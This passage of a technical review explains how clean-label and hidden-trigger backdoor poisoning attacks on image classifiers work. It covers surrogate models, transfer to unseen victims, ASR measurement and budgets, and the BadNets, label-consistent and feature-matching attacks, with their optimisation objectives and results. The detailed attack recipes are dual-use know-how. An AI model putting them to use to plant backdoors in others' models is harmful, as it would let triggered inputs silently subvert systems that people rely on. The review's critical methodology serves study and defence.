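# Clean-label backdoor triggers built on surrogate models: how and why they work on unseen victim models

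## Backdoors, surrogate models and the measurement of transfer

A backdoor attack makes a machine-learning model behave normally on ordinary inputs but give an answer the attacker chose whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. One way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, in which the attacker alters a small number of training examples before someone else trains the model on them. Large datasets make this feasible because nobody inspects every item. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum et al., 2021) gives the example of Open Images, a collection of about 9 million pictures scraped from the web.

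In a clean-label attack, every altered example keeps its correct label, so a person who checks the image and label together finds no error. The attacker usually cannot see the victim model, because someone else will train it later on the poisoned data. Many attackers therefore design the altered examples on a surrogate model, a stand-in that they train or borrow, and rely on the effect carrying over to the victim model. Most of the research concerns image classifiers.

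### One attack from start to finish

In *NARCISSUS*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) attacked classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs with 5,000 in each of ten classes. They chose "bird" as the target class, the one the attacker wants the victim model to assign to triggered images. The attacker trains a surrogate on some bird photographs and a public image collection that shares no classes with CIFAR-10, then uses it to compute a faint pattern that raises the surrogate's confidence that a bird is a bird. The attacker adds this pattern to 25 bird photographs, keeps their "bird" labels and supplies the photographs to the victim.

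The victim then trains as usual. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the labels. Because the pattern always appears with the label "bird", the network can lower its loss by treating the pattern as evidence for that label. Accuracy on clean test images barely changes, from 95.59% without poisoning to 95.20% with it.

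At test time the attacker adds the pattern, at three times its training strength, to a picture of something other than a bird, such as a truck. When ResNet-18, a common image network, was both surrogate and victim, the poisoned model classified 97.36% of such pictures as birds.

In a hidden-trigger attack, the trigger never appears in the victim's training data. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) uses a small colourful patch that appears only on test images. The poisoned training images carry faint changes, computed so that training on them pushes the weights in the direction that would make the model assign patched images to the target class.

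### Clean and dirty labels

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents a poisoned example as an image with the trigger applied, paired with a label. The attack is clean-label if the image keeps its original label, and dirty-label if the attacker has replaced it with the target label, as in the earliest backdoor experiments of 2017.

Clean-label poisoning is harder than dirty-label poisoning because the network can reach a low training loss without using the trigger. In a dirty-label attack, a picture of a truck with a trigger is labeled "bird", and only the trigger supports that label. In a clean-label attack, the picture does show a bird, so the network can learn the label from the wings and beak. Attack designers turned to surrogate models largely to overcome this competition from natural features, either by weakening those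 features or by finding a pattern that the network will learn alongside them.

### What the attacker knows

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, define transferability as the property that lets samples crafted on a surrogate remain successful against the real target. The term was already used in earlier work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters at test time to fool a trained model. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses it in that sense, to mean that an example crafted on one model also causes an error on another. Poisons have to do more to transfer, because they must act through the whole of the victim's training before anyone applies a trigger.

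Researchers distinguish three settings by how much the attacker knows about the victim model. In *Silent Killer*, Lederer, Maimon and Rokach (2023) call an attack white-box when the attacker knows the victim's architecture (the layout of its layers) and its weights, grey-box when the attacker knows only the architecture, and black-box when the attacker does not know the architecture. In Souri and colleagues' grey-box setting, the surrogate and victim share an architecture but start training from different random weights.

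Papers use "white-box" and "black-box" in different ways, which can mislead readers. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave rival attacks a ResNet-18 surrogate to match their ResNet-18 victim and called this white-box, but it is grey-box by the definitions above. The survey by Abbasi and colleagues uses the same terms to describe what the defender can see. A black-box attacker can still know something about the training data, and how much varies between papers. Lederer and colleagues assume access to the victim's training set even in their black-box tests, whereas the attacker of Zeng and colleagues has only target-class examples and related public images.

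The victim's starting point matters as much as the attacker's knowledge. A victim that trains from scratch starts with random weights, so the final weights do not exist when the attacker prepares the poisons. A victim that fine-tunes starts with a network already trained on other data. It may update every weight, or freeze the feature extractor (the layers that turn an image into a list of numbers) and train only a last layer on top. An attacker who has the same frozen extractor knows nearly all of the finished model in advance.

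Schwarzschild and colleagues measured the size of that advantage on CIFAR-10, with poisons making up 1% of the training data in every setting. They tested the Bullseye Polytope attack, which uses no trigger and targets a single chosen test image. It succeeded in 85.0% of trials when the victim used a frozen feature extractor that the attacker also had, 8.5% when the victim used extractors with other architectures, and 2.33% when the victim trained from scratch. Success rates measured with fine-tuning are therefore a poor guide to how well an attack works against victims trained from scratch.

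### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test images from non-target classes that the victim assigns to the target class. Misclassifications into other classes do not count. When Souri and colleagues tested their patch on ResNet-18, the poisoned victims assigned 85.27% of patched images to the target class and classified 12.96% correctly. They assigned the remaining 1.8% or so to other incorrect classes.

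The meaning of an ASR depends on which images are in the denominator. An all-to-one attack aims to send every other class to the target, and its ASR covers all of them, nine on CIFAR-10. A source-specific, or one-to-one, attack aims to convert a single source class, and its ASR counts only triggered images from that class. *Sleeper Agent* and *Silent Killer* report source-specific rates, while *NARCISSUS* and *Checkerboard* report all-to-one rates for their own attacks. An ASR of 80% therefore describes a much broader effect in the last two papers than in the first two.

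Source-specific results also depend on which classes are paired. Lederer and colleagues tested a simple clean-label attack on all 90 ordered pairs of digits in MNIST, a set of handwritten numerals. The mean ASR was 78.72%, but one pair gave only 24.65%. Averages over many random pairs are more informative than a single example, but they still have wide margins of error.

A smaller problem is that the formula in Abbasi and colleagues takes the probability over the whole test set, including images that already belong to the target class. With ten balanced classes, a trigger with no effect would then score close to 10%, because the victim would still classify most target-class images correctly.

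### Poison budgets

Researchers state the poison budget as a share of either the whole training set or the target class. The 25 bird photographs in the example above are 25/50,000, or 0.05%, of CIFAR-10, and 25/5,000, or 0.5%, of the birds. With k classes of equal size, the share of the target class is k times the share of the whole set, so the same overall percentage requires an attacker to poison a larger share of the target class as the number of classes rises.

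| Dataset and source | Training images | Target-class images | Poisons | Share of all images | Share of target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues | 50,000 | 5,000 | 25 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Souri and colleagues | 50,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 1% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100, Yang and colleagues | 50,000 | 500 | 50 | 0.1% | 10% |
| IN-100 (100 ImageNet classes), Yang and colleagues | 129,395 | 1,300 | 520 | 0.4% | 40% |

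The last row shows why one percentage is not enough to describe a poisoning budget. A budget of 0.4% of the training set requires the attacker to alter 40% of the target class's images. On CIFAR-100, a clean-label budget of 1% would mean altering every image in the class.

Even together, the two percentages are not enough to make experiments comparable. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 1% while changing the size of the training set, and attack success rates shifted with no consistent trend. A fair comparison needs the same dataset at the same size, or at least the absolute number of poisons.

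### Perturbation bounds and magnification

Attackers limit the change to each pixel so that the altered images still look natural. Digital images store each colour value as a number from 0 to 255, so a perturbation bound of 16/255 lets each value change by at most 16, about 6% of the range. This is a limit on the l-infinity norm, the size of the largest single change. It does not limit how many pixels can change, so the pattern may cover the whole image.

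The bound usually applies only to the training images. At test time, Zeng and colleagues tripled their trigger from 16/255 to 48/255, a practice known as test-time magnification. They argue that test inputs receive less scrutiny than training data because test inputs often arrive online and need an immediate answer. The difference is even larger in the hidden-trigger attacks, where the poisons stay within 16/255 but the patch on the test image replaces the pixels beneath it.

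Magnification, or strengthening the trigger at test time, can greatly raise the attack success rate (ASR) without any change to the poisoned model. In one CIFAR-10 test by Yang and colleagues, 20 poisoned training images carried a trigger of strength 4/255. The victim's ASR was 37.47% when test images carried the trigger at 4/255 and 95.92% when they carried it at 10/255. A comparison of two attacks with equal training bounds is therefore fair only if their test-time strengths are also equal.

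### The transfer gap

The transfer gap is the ASR when surrogate and victim share an architecture, minus the ASR when they differ. This definition does not specify which of the two models to hold fixed, and the figures in *Sleeper Agent* show that the choice matters. The ASR was 85.27% when ResNet-18 was both surrogate and victim. Poisons from a ResNet-18 surrogate reached 29.10% on MobileNetV2, a compact network for mobile devices, and 31.96% on VGG11, an older and simpler design. With the surrogate held fixed, the gaps are 56.17 and 53.31 percentage points.

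MobileNetV2 and VGG11, however, may be harder to poison than ResNet-18, whatever the surrogate. Poisons that Souri and colleagues crafted on a MobileNetV2 surrogate for a MobileNetV2 victim reached 72.92%, and those crafted on VGG11 for a VGG11 victim reached 75.15%. The gaps shrink to 43.82 and 43.19 points when both attacks being compared target the same victim architecture, and these smaller gaps better measure what the attacker loses by not knowing that architecture.

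Neither version is precise to the decimal. The same-architecture rates have margins of five or six points either way, and in a second test in the same paper the VGG11 figure was 86.60%, which would widen that gap to 54.64 points.

The gap can also be negative. When Zeng and colleagues attacked EfficientNet-B0, another compact network, a surrogate of the same architecture gave an ASR of 87.82% and a ResNet-18 surrogate gave 99.97%, a gap of −12.15 points. A gap near zero doesn't show that an attack is strong, because an attack that fails with every surrogate also has a gap near zero, so the gap is informative only alongside the ASRs used to calculate it.

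### The clean-victim control

A high ASR on an unseen architecture does not by itself prove that the poisoned images had any effect. A trigger optimised on a surrogate may also fool other networks trained without any poisoned images. In that case, the trigger is an ordinary test-time adversarial perturbation, and it succeeds across architectures without a backdoor, through the transfer that *Defense That Attacks* defines.

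As a control, the experimenter trains the same victim architecture on clean data, applies the same trigger to the same test images at the same strength, and measures the percentage classified as the target class. This is the response before poisoning, and subtracting it from the poisoned victim's ASR gives the learned response. If a trigger sent 60% of images to the target class on a clean victim and 90% on a poisoned one, the poisons would have added 30 percentage points. Reporting only the 90% ASR would make their effect look three times as large.

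Few papers explicitly report the control, which is the trigger's success rate on clean models. Yang and colleagues found that their trigger succeeded at most 5.20% of the time there. On CIFAR-10, its success rate on the poisoned victim was 95.72%, so the learned response accounts for at least 90.52 percentage points. They report no such control for the rival triggers in their comparison. Lederer and colleagues plotted the effect of their optimised trigger with and without poisoning, which is the right comparison for an attack of that type.

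The evidence in *NARCISSUS* is less clear because the 0.44% ASR it lists for a clean CIFAR-10 model appears in two comparisons that involve different triggers. The figure may therefore not measure the response to the magnified *NARCISSUS* trigger. This matters for the negative gap above, since a trigger at 48/255 is more likely to fool a clean network than one at 16/255.

### Architecture, data and procedure

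Surrogate and victim models can differ in more than architecture. Suciu and colleagues describe an attacker along four dimensions: the input features the attacker knows, the learning algorithm, the training instances, and the features the attacker can modify. Separating the algorithm from the instances is useful because most "black-box" tests of backdoors vary the architecture but keep the same training data. Dividing the algorithm further, into architecture and training procedure, also helps.

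Training data are mismatched when the surrogate is trained on different images from the victim. Zeng and colleagues' main experiment had this mismatch, since they trained the surrogate for CIFAR-10 first on Tiny-ImageNet, which has different classes, and then on CIFAR-10 images of birds. *Sleeper Agent* and *Silent Killer* report black-box results without this mismatch.

The training procedure includes the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), the learning schedule and augmentation (the random crops and flips that victims commonly apply to their images). Schwarzschild and colleagues found that standard augmentation cut the success of two triggerless attacks from 92% to 51.00% and from 88% to 19.09%. To isolate the effect of a mismatch in training procedure, an experimenter would change the procedure for either the surrogate or the victim and keep the other fixed. *Enhancing All-to-X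 Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025), which studies attacks with several target classes, keeps the victim fixed and varies the surrogate's optimiser as well as its architecture.

A victim may change both data and procedure by adding synthetic pictures from an image generator to its training set, which dilutes the poisons and may also distort them. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) reports that most of the clean-label attacks it tested grew weaker on average under this treatment, with a drop of 14.84% for COMBAT, an attack that trains a network to generate its triggers.

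## 2017–2019: fixed triggers with wrong and with correct labels

The first backdoor attacks needed no surrogate model. Their designers picked a trigger by hand, added it to training images and gave those images the wrong label. Researchers began using surrogates when they tried to get the same effect with correct labels and found that a hand-picked trigger was no longer enough.

### BadNets

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who pays someone else to train a network. The attacker is the trainer and controls the data, labels and training settings, while the customer checks only the accuracy on clean images. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, the trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of them in the bottom right corner. Gu and colleagues added the trigger to copies of some training images, changed the copies' labels, and trained the network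 on the enlarged set. They repeated this for all 90 pairings of a true digit with a wrong label. At most 0.09% of triggered test images were not classified as the attacker's chosen digit, and the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

They then used a dataset of 8,612 photographs of American road signs, with stickers about the size of a Post-it note as triggers. The poisoned networks classified stop signs as speed-limit signs 90.3% of the time when the sticker was a yellow square, 94.2% when it was a picture of a bomb and 93.7% when it was a flower.

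For a variant of the attack that used random wrong labels, Gu and colleagues also ran something close to a clean-victim control by testing the yellow square on an honestly trained network. The square lowered that network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. The poisoned network classified only 1.3% of images with the square correctly, so the poisoning accounts for most of the loss in accuracy.

*BadNets* includes a transfer learning experiment in which the attacker supplies a trained network instead of poisoned data. A user takes the poisoned network for American signs and retrains its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The sticker then reduces accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%, compared with a drop from 72.7% to 70.2% in a network that was never poisoned. The experiment doesn't show whether poisoned images alone would affect a network that someone else trains.

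In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) reproduced the attack on CIFAR-10. They trained a standard residual network (ResNet) without adjusting the training to suit the attack, and 75 mislabelled images, 0.15% of the training set, were enough to plant the backdoor.

### Blended triggers

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the victim's architecture nor its training data and can only add a few images. Their blended trigger is a faint overlay. If x is the original image and k is the pattern, the poisoned image is

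αk + (1 − α)x,

where α, the blend ratio, sets how visible the pattern is. They used a Hello Kitty cartoon and a square of random noise as patterns, and computed neither on a model. The poisons were photographs of various people, all labelled as the target person.

The main victim was DeepID, a face-recognition network they trained from scratch on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. With 115 poisons carrying the noise pattern at α = 0.2, the ASR was 53.74% when test images carried it at the same ratio and 97.43% at α = 0.5. This is an early case of test-time magnification. The measure was stricter than usual because a classification counted only if the victim's confidence exceeded 0.85.

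The 115 poisons would make up roughly a fifth of the images under an average target's name, since the average person in the collection has only about 470 frames. They are about 0.02% of the whole collection.

Chen and colleagues also tried the patterns on VGG-Face, a network already trained on clean faces, and retrained only its last layer on the poisoned data.

| Pattern | Blend ratio, training / test | Victim | Poisons | ASR |
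|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 / 0.2 | DeepID | 1,154 | 99.99% |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 / 0.2 | VGG-Face | 1,154 | 92.70% |
| Random noise | 0.2 / 0.5 | DeepID | 115 | 97.43% |
| Random noise | 0.2 / 0.5 | VGG-Face | 11 | 99.86% |

The cartoon trigger worked less well on VGG-Face than on DeepID, while the noise trigger worked better on VGG-Face with a tenth of the poisons. The two victims differ in both training procedure and architecture, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It does show that a trigger's strength can vary between victims even when there is no surrogate that could differ from them.

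### Why the label matters

Mislabelled poisons are easy to find. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used its loss to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of which were poisoned. The roughly 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisons, whereas a random sample of that size would contain fewer than one on average. A person looking at those 20 would see at once that the labels were wrong.

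To avoid wrong labels, Turner and colleagues put the *BadNets* trigger only on images that already belonged to the target class, but they found this ineffective. Even when they poisoned 1,250 images, a quarter of the target class, the ASR exceeded 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes. The same trigger had needed 75 images when the labels were wrong.

A simple model shows where the difference comes from. Take a linear classifier that decides whether an image belongs to the target class. It multiplies each pixel value in the image x by a weight and adds up the results, giving a score w·x. It then converts the score into a confidence p, between 0 and 1, that the image belongs to the class:

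p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x)).

For an image with the target label, the logistic loss is −log p. Its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, is −(1 − p)x. One training step moves the weights the opposite way, by η(1 − p)x, where η is the learning rate, so an image that the classifier already gets right, with p near 1, barely moves the weights.

A poison is an image plus a trigger, x + t. The trigger's effect on the classifier is w·t, the amount that adding t contributes to the score of any image. One step on one poison changes this effect by

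η(1 − p)(x + t)·t = η(1 − p)(‖t‖² + x·t).

Here ‖t‖² is the sum of the squares of the trigger's pixel changes. If the trigger is uncorrelated with the image, x·t is close to zero, and each poison adds the learning rate times (1 − p)‖t‖².

Suppose the trigger shifts each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by 16/255, half of them up and half down. Its squared norm is 3,072 × (16/255)², or about 12.1. Suppose also that the learning rate is 0.01 and one step adds up the gradients of 25 poisons. If the poisons are mislabelled and the classifier gives their label a confidence of 0.02, the trigger's effect grows by 25 × 0.01 × 0.98 × 12.1, or about 2.96, which multiplies the odds of the target class by about 19. If they are correctly labelled and the confidence is 0.98, the effect grows by about 0.06, which raises the odds by about 6%.

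This is an illustration rather than evidence, because deep networks are not linear and p changes during training. At the start of training, a network recognises neither birds nor triggers, so it learns almost as much from a correctly labelled poison as from a mislabelled one. The difference grows once the network has learned to recognise birds, because p is then high for a correctly labelled poison, while 1 − p stays large for a mislabelled one until the network has learned the trigger.

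The model also explains why strong poisons with wrong labels are easy to catch. A large 1 − p makes a mislabelled poison effective, but it also makes the loss −log p large, which puts the poison at the top of the ranking.

One result from Chen and colleagues fits the other factor, the squared norm. They drew faint glasses on 57 mislabelled face photographs. Medium or large purple sunglasses gave an ASR above 90%, while large black-framed reading glasses gave 7.25%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses were easier to learn because they change a larger area of the face. The two patterns also differ in colour and shape, so the comparison is only suggestive.

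### A clean-label trigger without a surrogate

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, kept the labels correct and compensated with a pattern that covers the whole image and a large number of poisons. Their attacker knows nothing about the victim model. For traffic signs, the trigger is a set of faint vertical stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave across the image:

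v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πjf/m).

Here v(i, j) is the amount added to the pixel in row i and column j, m is the number of columns, f is the number of waves across the image, and Δ is the strength. For MNIST they instead used a ramp, a background that brightens slowly from left to right. A network can easily detect a ramp on the nearly uniform dark background behind the digits, but the ramp disappears among the textures of a traffic sign. The attacker therefore needs no model but must know what the data look like.

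On MNIST, poisoning 20% of the images of the digit 4, about 1,200 pictures, gave an ASR of 23%. Poisoning 40% gave 69%, and a stronger ramp at test time raised this to 92%. For the digit 2, the ASR was 77% with 20% of the class poisoned, 71% with 30%, and 85% with 40%. The dip at 30% suggests that the ASR varies by several points between training runs.

For the traffic-sign task, Barni and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small early network, on 16 German signs with about 1,000 images each. They added stripes of strength 20, on the 0–255 scale, to 20% of the target class's images. With a danger sign as the target, the ASR ranged from 26% to 78%, depending on the strength of the stripes at test time. These figures are averages over only the seven source classes on which the attack worked best, so an ASR over all the other classes would be lower.

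Barni and colleagues estimate that an attack with correct labels needs ten times as many poisons. They compare their own 20–40% with the 1–4% needed by an earlier attack with wrong labels, but they do not state what the 1–4% is a share of. Their own figure is a share of one class, and 20% of one digit is about 2% of MNIST. If the earlier figure is a share of the whole training set, most of the tenfold difference disappears. The experiment by Turner and colleagues is better evidence of how much harder correct labels make the attack, because it used the same trigger, dataset and network throughout.

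Barni and colleagues warn that poisoning too much of the target class would stop the network from learning what the real signs look like. They want it to treat the stripes as sufficient for the class but not necessary. Turner and colleagues saw this happen with their own attack. When they poisoned all 5,000 images of a class, the victim came to rely completely on the trigger and misclassified every clean image of that class.

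The stripes do not depend on a model, so an attacker can use the same poisons against any architecture, but Barni and colleagues tested only one network per dataset. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) later reported results on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. With 500 randomly chosen clean-label poisons per trigger, the ASR was 35.55% for the sinusoidal stripes, 23.10% for a blended trigger and 11.26% for the *BadNets* trigger.

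### The label-consistent attack and its surrogate

Turner and colleagues instead raised 1 − p. Their label-consistent attack alters each target-class image to make it hard for a network to classify, then adds a fixed trigger. Standard training adjusts the weights more for examples the network gets wrong, so the altered images have a larger influence. The trigger is also the only feature shared by all these images that makes their label easy to predict.

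The surrogate enters at the first of these two steps. The attacker takes a classifier that is already trained, with weights θ, and looks for the altered image that this classifier finds hardest to label correctly:

x_adv = argmax L(x′, y, θ), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

L is the classifier's loss, x is the original photograph, y is its correct label and ε limits the size of the change. This is the usual way to make an adversarial example, but the attacker applies it to a training image and keeps the label. If the photograph shows a bird, the result still looks like a bird to a person, but the surrogate tends to classify it as something else. The attacker then adds a small black-and-white pattern in a corner. At test time, the attacker adds only this pattern to an ordinary picture, without using the surrogate.

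The perturbation could have an l2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes) of at most 300 on the 0–255 scale. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, this limit allows a change of about 5.4 per value, though a single value can change by much more. With 75 such images, the ASR passed 50% for five of the ten target classes. Without the perturbation, fewer than 300 correctly labelled images had no useful effect.

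These results come from a fully visible trigger and a victim model trained without augmentation. When training included random crops and flips, a trigger in a single corner became almost useless. A trigger copied into all four corners worked better with augmentation than without it. Turner and colleagues conjecture that augmentation makes the natural features harder to learn, which makes the network rely more on the trigger.

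They also tested a much fainter trigger, with an amplitude of 16 instead of 255, which needed about 300 poisons. Wherever the faint trigger reached an ASR above 20%, using the full-strength pattern at test time raised the ASR to nearly 100%.

To check the mechanism, Turner and colleagues tracked the victim's loss on the poisoned images during training. With the trigger in place, the loss was as low as on clean images, and often lower. When they measured the loss on the same images without the trigger, it stayed high until the end of training. The victim had learned to label these images by their trigger rather than their content. This is direct evidence that the mechanism illustrated by the linear model also occurs in a deep network.

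Making an image hard to classify is not enough. Turner and colleagues also produced hard images with a generative adversarial network, a model that synthesises pictures, by blending each photograph part of the way towards another class. These poisons worked less well than the ones from the surrogate. The researchers' explanation is that the blended pictures are blurred and contain few strong features of any kind. A network trained on them learns to use the trigger when other features are weak, and then ignores it on a sharp photograph of a truck. Adversarial perturbations add features of a wrong class, so the network has to learn to rely on the trigger strongly enough to override them. Similarly, adding a little random noise to the poisoned images helped the attack, but adding a lot wiped out the natural features and harmed it.

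### Poisons made on one architecture and used on another

In the label-consistent attack, the perturbation has to transfer from the surrogate to the victim, but the trigger does not, because it was designed without using a model. An image that is hard for the surrogate to classify must also be hard for the victim, and must stay hard while the victim's weights change. Turner and colleagues expected the perturbation to transfer because earlier work had found that adversarial examples often fool networks of other architectures.

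Their main experiments assumed an attacker who knew the victim's architecture. In an appendix, they tested an attacker with less information, who used a VGG-style surrogate against a ResNet victim. The surrogate was trained on CINIC-10, which has the same classes as CIFAR-10 but many different images. They chose this pairing as a hard case because adversarial examples transfer relatively poorly between VGG-style networks and ResNets. The attack was weaker but still clearly more effective than correctly labelled poisons without a perturbation. Because the architecture and training data changed together, the result does not show how much each change weakened the attack.

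In *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) made label-consistent poisons for CIFAR-10 on a VGG-16 surrogate and trained two victims on them that differed only in architecture. The ASR was 86.99% on VGG-16 and 65.78% on ResNet-18. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the perturbations, which depend on the model that produced them.

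That explanation is plausible, but the test cannot confirm it. Zhu and colleagues did not report results for a ResNet-18 victim with poisons from a ResNet-18 surrogate, so ResNet-18 may be harder to poison with this trigger, as VGG-Face was with the Hello Kitty pattern. They also tested only one unfamiliar architecture.

The large poisoning budget also makes the 65.78% hard to interpret. A poisoning rate of 8% on CIFAR-10 means 4,000 images, which is 80% of the target class and more than 50 times the 75 images with which Turner and colleagues had some success. With so many poisons, the trigger might have had some effect on ResNet-18 even without the perturbations. Training a third victim on 4,000 images with the trigger but no perturbation would have shown how much of the 65.78% came from the surrogate.

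On larger images, the attack failed even without a change of architecture. Zhu and colleagues poisoned 80% of the target class in a dataset of faces from 20 people and measured an ASR of 4.55% on both VGG-16 and ResNet-18. On 100 classes from ImageNet, the rates were 0.72% and 0.82%, respectively.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers*, reported a similar result on ten ImageNet classes. Their perturbations achieved a 95.69% fooling rate, but the backdoor's ASR was only 15.03%. The victim was a pretrained ResNet-18 that made just one pass through the poisoned data, which may have been too little to learn the trigger. Under the same conditions, a pattern of random noise over the whole image, with correct labels and no surrogate, reached an ASR of 41.29%.

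## 2019–2021: hidden triggers made by matching features

The label-consistent attack leaves its trigger in the training images, where a careful inspector may notice it. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, kept the trigger, a small coloured patch, out of the training images. Their poisons are photographs of the target class with faint changes. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks* (2024) divides the clean-label attacks that followed Turner and colleagues into hidden-trigger attacks and attacks based on the design of the trigger.

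The surrogate matters more here than in the label-consistent attack, because only the changes computed on it link the patch to the target class. Saha and colleagues assumed a victim who downloads a network already trained on a large dataset, keeps its feature extractor and trains a new last layer on images from the web.

### Matching a patched image

Suppose the attacker wants patched trucks to pass for birds. The attacker pastes the patch on a truck photograph to get s̃, then takes a bird photograph t and looks for a poison z that solves

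minimise ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖² subject to ‖z − t‖∞ < ε,

where f(x) is the list of features that the extractor computes from an image x. The constraint is the perturbation bound, so a person still sees a bird. The objective brings the poison's features close to those of the patched truck. Saha and colleagues set ε to 16 on the 0–255 scale and took f from the second-to-last layer of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier.

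The last layer receives only the features, so if the altered bird's features perfectly match those of a patched truck, training the layer on the bird has the same effect as training it on the truck with the label "bird". The poison looks correctly labeled to a human inspector but acts as a dirty-label poison on the only layer the victim trains.

A frozen extractor with a new last layer is a linear classifier whose inputs are features instead of pixels, so the earlier linear model applies directly. With two classes, one training step on the poison raises the target-class score of another patched truck, s̃′, by

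η(1 − p) f(z)·f(s̃′).

The confidence p is low because the poison has the features of a truck, and the dot product is large because those features resemble the ones in s̃′. The step also raises the score of trucks without a patch. The victim's clean truck photographs push that score back down, but no clean examples counteract the step's effect on the patch.

### From one image to a whole class

Saha and colleagues note that a poison made from one pair of photographs may work only on the same truck with the patch in the same place. They therefore drew new source photographs and patch positions at every step of the optimisation. For a single poison, this minimises the average distance

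E‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖² = ‖f(z) − μ‖² + E‖f(s̃) − μ‖²,

where μ is the average feature vector of the patched source images. The poison affects only the first term, so the optimisation pulls it towards μ. Features that belong to one truck or one corner of the picture largely average out, while those common to patched trucks remain.

A single average represents a varied class poorly, so Saha and colleagues made many poisons together. At each step, they drew as many patched source images as there were poisons, paired each poison with the nearest unpaired image in feature space, and moved it towards that image. Without the one-to-one pairing, all the poisons could have clustered around a few patched images and left the rest of the class uncovered.

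The attack succeeds less often when the patch must work on images from any class rather than from one source class. In a test with 20 ImageNet classes and 400 poisons, the ASR was 30.7% for any class and 69.3% for one.

### Results with a known extractor

In the main experiment, Saha and colleagues used ten random pairs of ImageNet classes, such as theatre curtain and plunger. For each pair, they added 100 poisons to 800 clean images of the target class, so poisons made up about 11% of that class. They then retrained only AlexNet's last layer to tell the two classes apart. The patch covered less than 2% of the image and appeared at random positions on photographs the attacker had not used.

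They reported the accuracy on patched source images. With only two classes, every misclassified image is assigned to the target class, so the ASR is 100% minus that accuracy. They also reported the accuracy of a clean victim as a control.

| Class pairs | ASR on clean victim | ASR on poisoned victim |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, random | 1.3% | 56.3% |
| ImageNet, hand-picked | 0.3% | 57.2% |
| ImageNet, two dog breeds | 5.3% | 58.1% |
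| CIFAR-10, random | 0.7% | 81.8% |

The learned response exceeds 50 percentage points in every row. The CIFAR-10 figure comes from an easier test, which used 800 poisons alongside 1,500 clean target-class images and always placed the patch in the same corner.

Increasing the perturbation bound from 8 to 32 raised the attack success rate on random ImageNet pairs only from 54.0% to 57.8%. Enlarging the patch from 15×15 to 60×60 pixels raised it from 37.0% to 88.2%. However, a large patch can also hide the object, and Saha and colleagues don't report a control that tests the 60×60 patch on a model trained on clean data.

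Their comparison with *BadNets* supports the idea that the last layer treats these poisons as mislabelled. Fifty hidden-trigger poisons gave an ASR of 39.5%, against 44.5% for 50 visibly patched and mislabelled images. With 400 poisons, the rates were 78.6% and 77.7%. Turner and colleagues had found that using correct labels weakened the attack, but this effect almost disappears when the victim keeps the attacker's extractor.

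A two-class task makes the attack look stronger, because any misclassification counts as a success. When Saha and colleagues retrained the last layer for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, 400 poisons gave an attack success rate of 36% and 1,000 poisons gave 63.4%. Each class had around 1,100 clean training images, so the 1,000 poisons made up nearly half of the target class.

Three years later, Subramanya, Saha and colleagues repeated the 1,000-class test on six other networks in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022), with 600 poisons for each pair and all layers but the last frozen. The average ASR was 34.8% on ResNet-50, 41.8% on ResNet-18 and 55.0% on VGG16. On three vision transformers it was 38.4%, 61.4% and 83.9%. Clean victim models had an ASR of 0% in every case.

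On ResNet-50, the same ten class pairs gave rates from 6% to 60%, so feature matching is not limited to AlexNet, though the result depends heavily on the classes. Subramanya and colleagues did not test poisons made with one network on another.

### When the victim has other features

Saha and colleagues expected the attack to weaken if the victim retrained more layers, because the matched features would then change. To test this, they matched features at an earlier layer of AlexNet and retrained the three layers above it from scratch. The ASR was 35.4%, down from 49.6% when the victim retrained only the last layer. But the matched layer stayed frozen in both cases, so the attacker still knew the features the victim's new layers were trained on.

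Now suppose the victim has a different extractor, g. The attacker has made f(z) resemble f(s̃), but g(z) need not resemble g(s̃). If the faint changes have little effect on g, the victim confidently classifies the poison as a bird, so 1 − p is small, and g(z) has no special connection with the patch.

Training the victim model longer cannot create the missing connection, because no training image contains the patch. The label-consistent attack has less of this problem because its trigger is in the training images.

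Training the victim from scratch adds another obstacle, because its feature extractor develops as it learns to separate birds from trucks, and the poisons are labeled "bird" throughout. Even if the poisons resembled trucks early in training, the victim could reduce its loss by learning features that group them with the other birds.

### The 2021 benchmark

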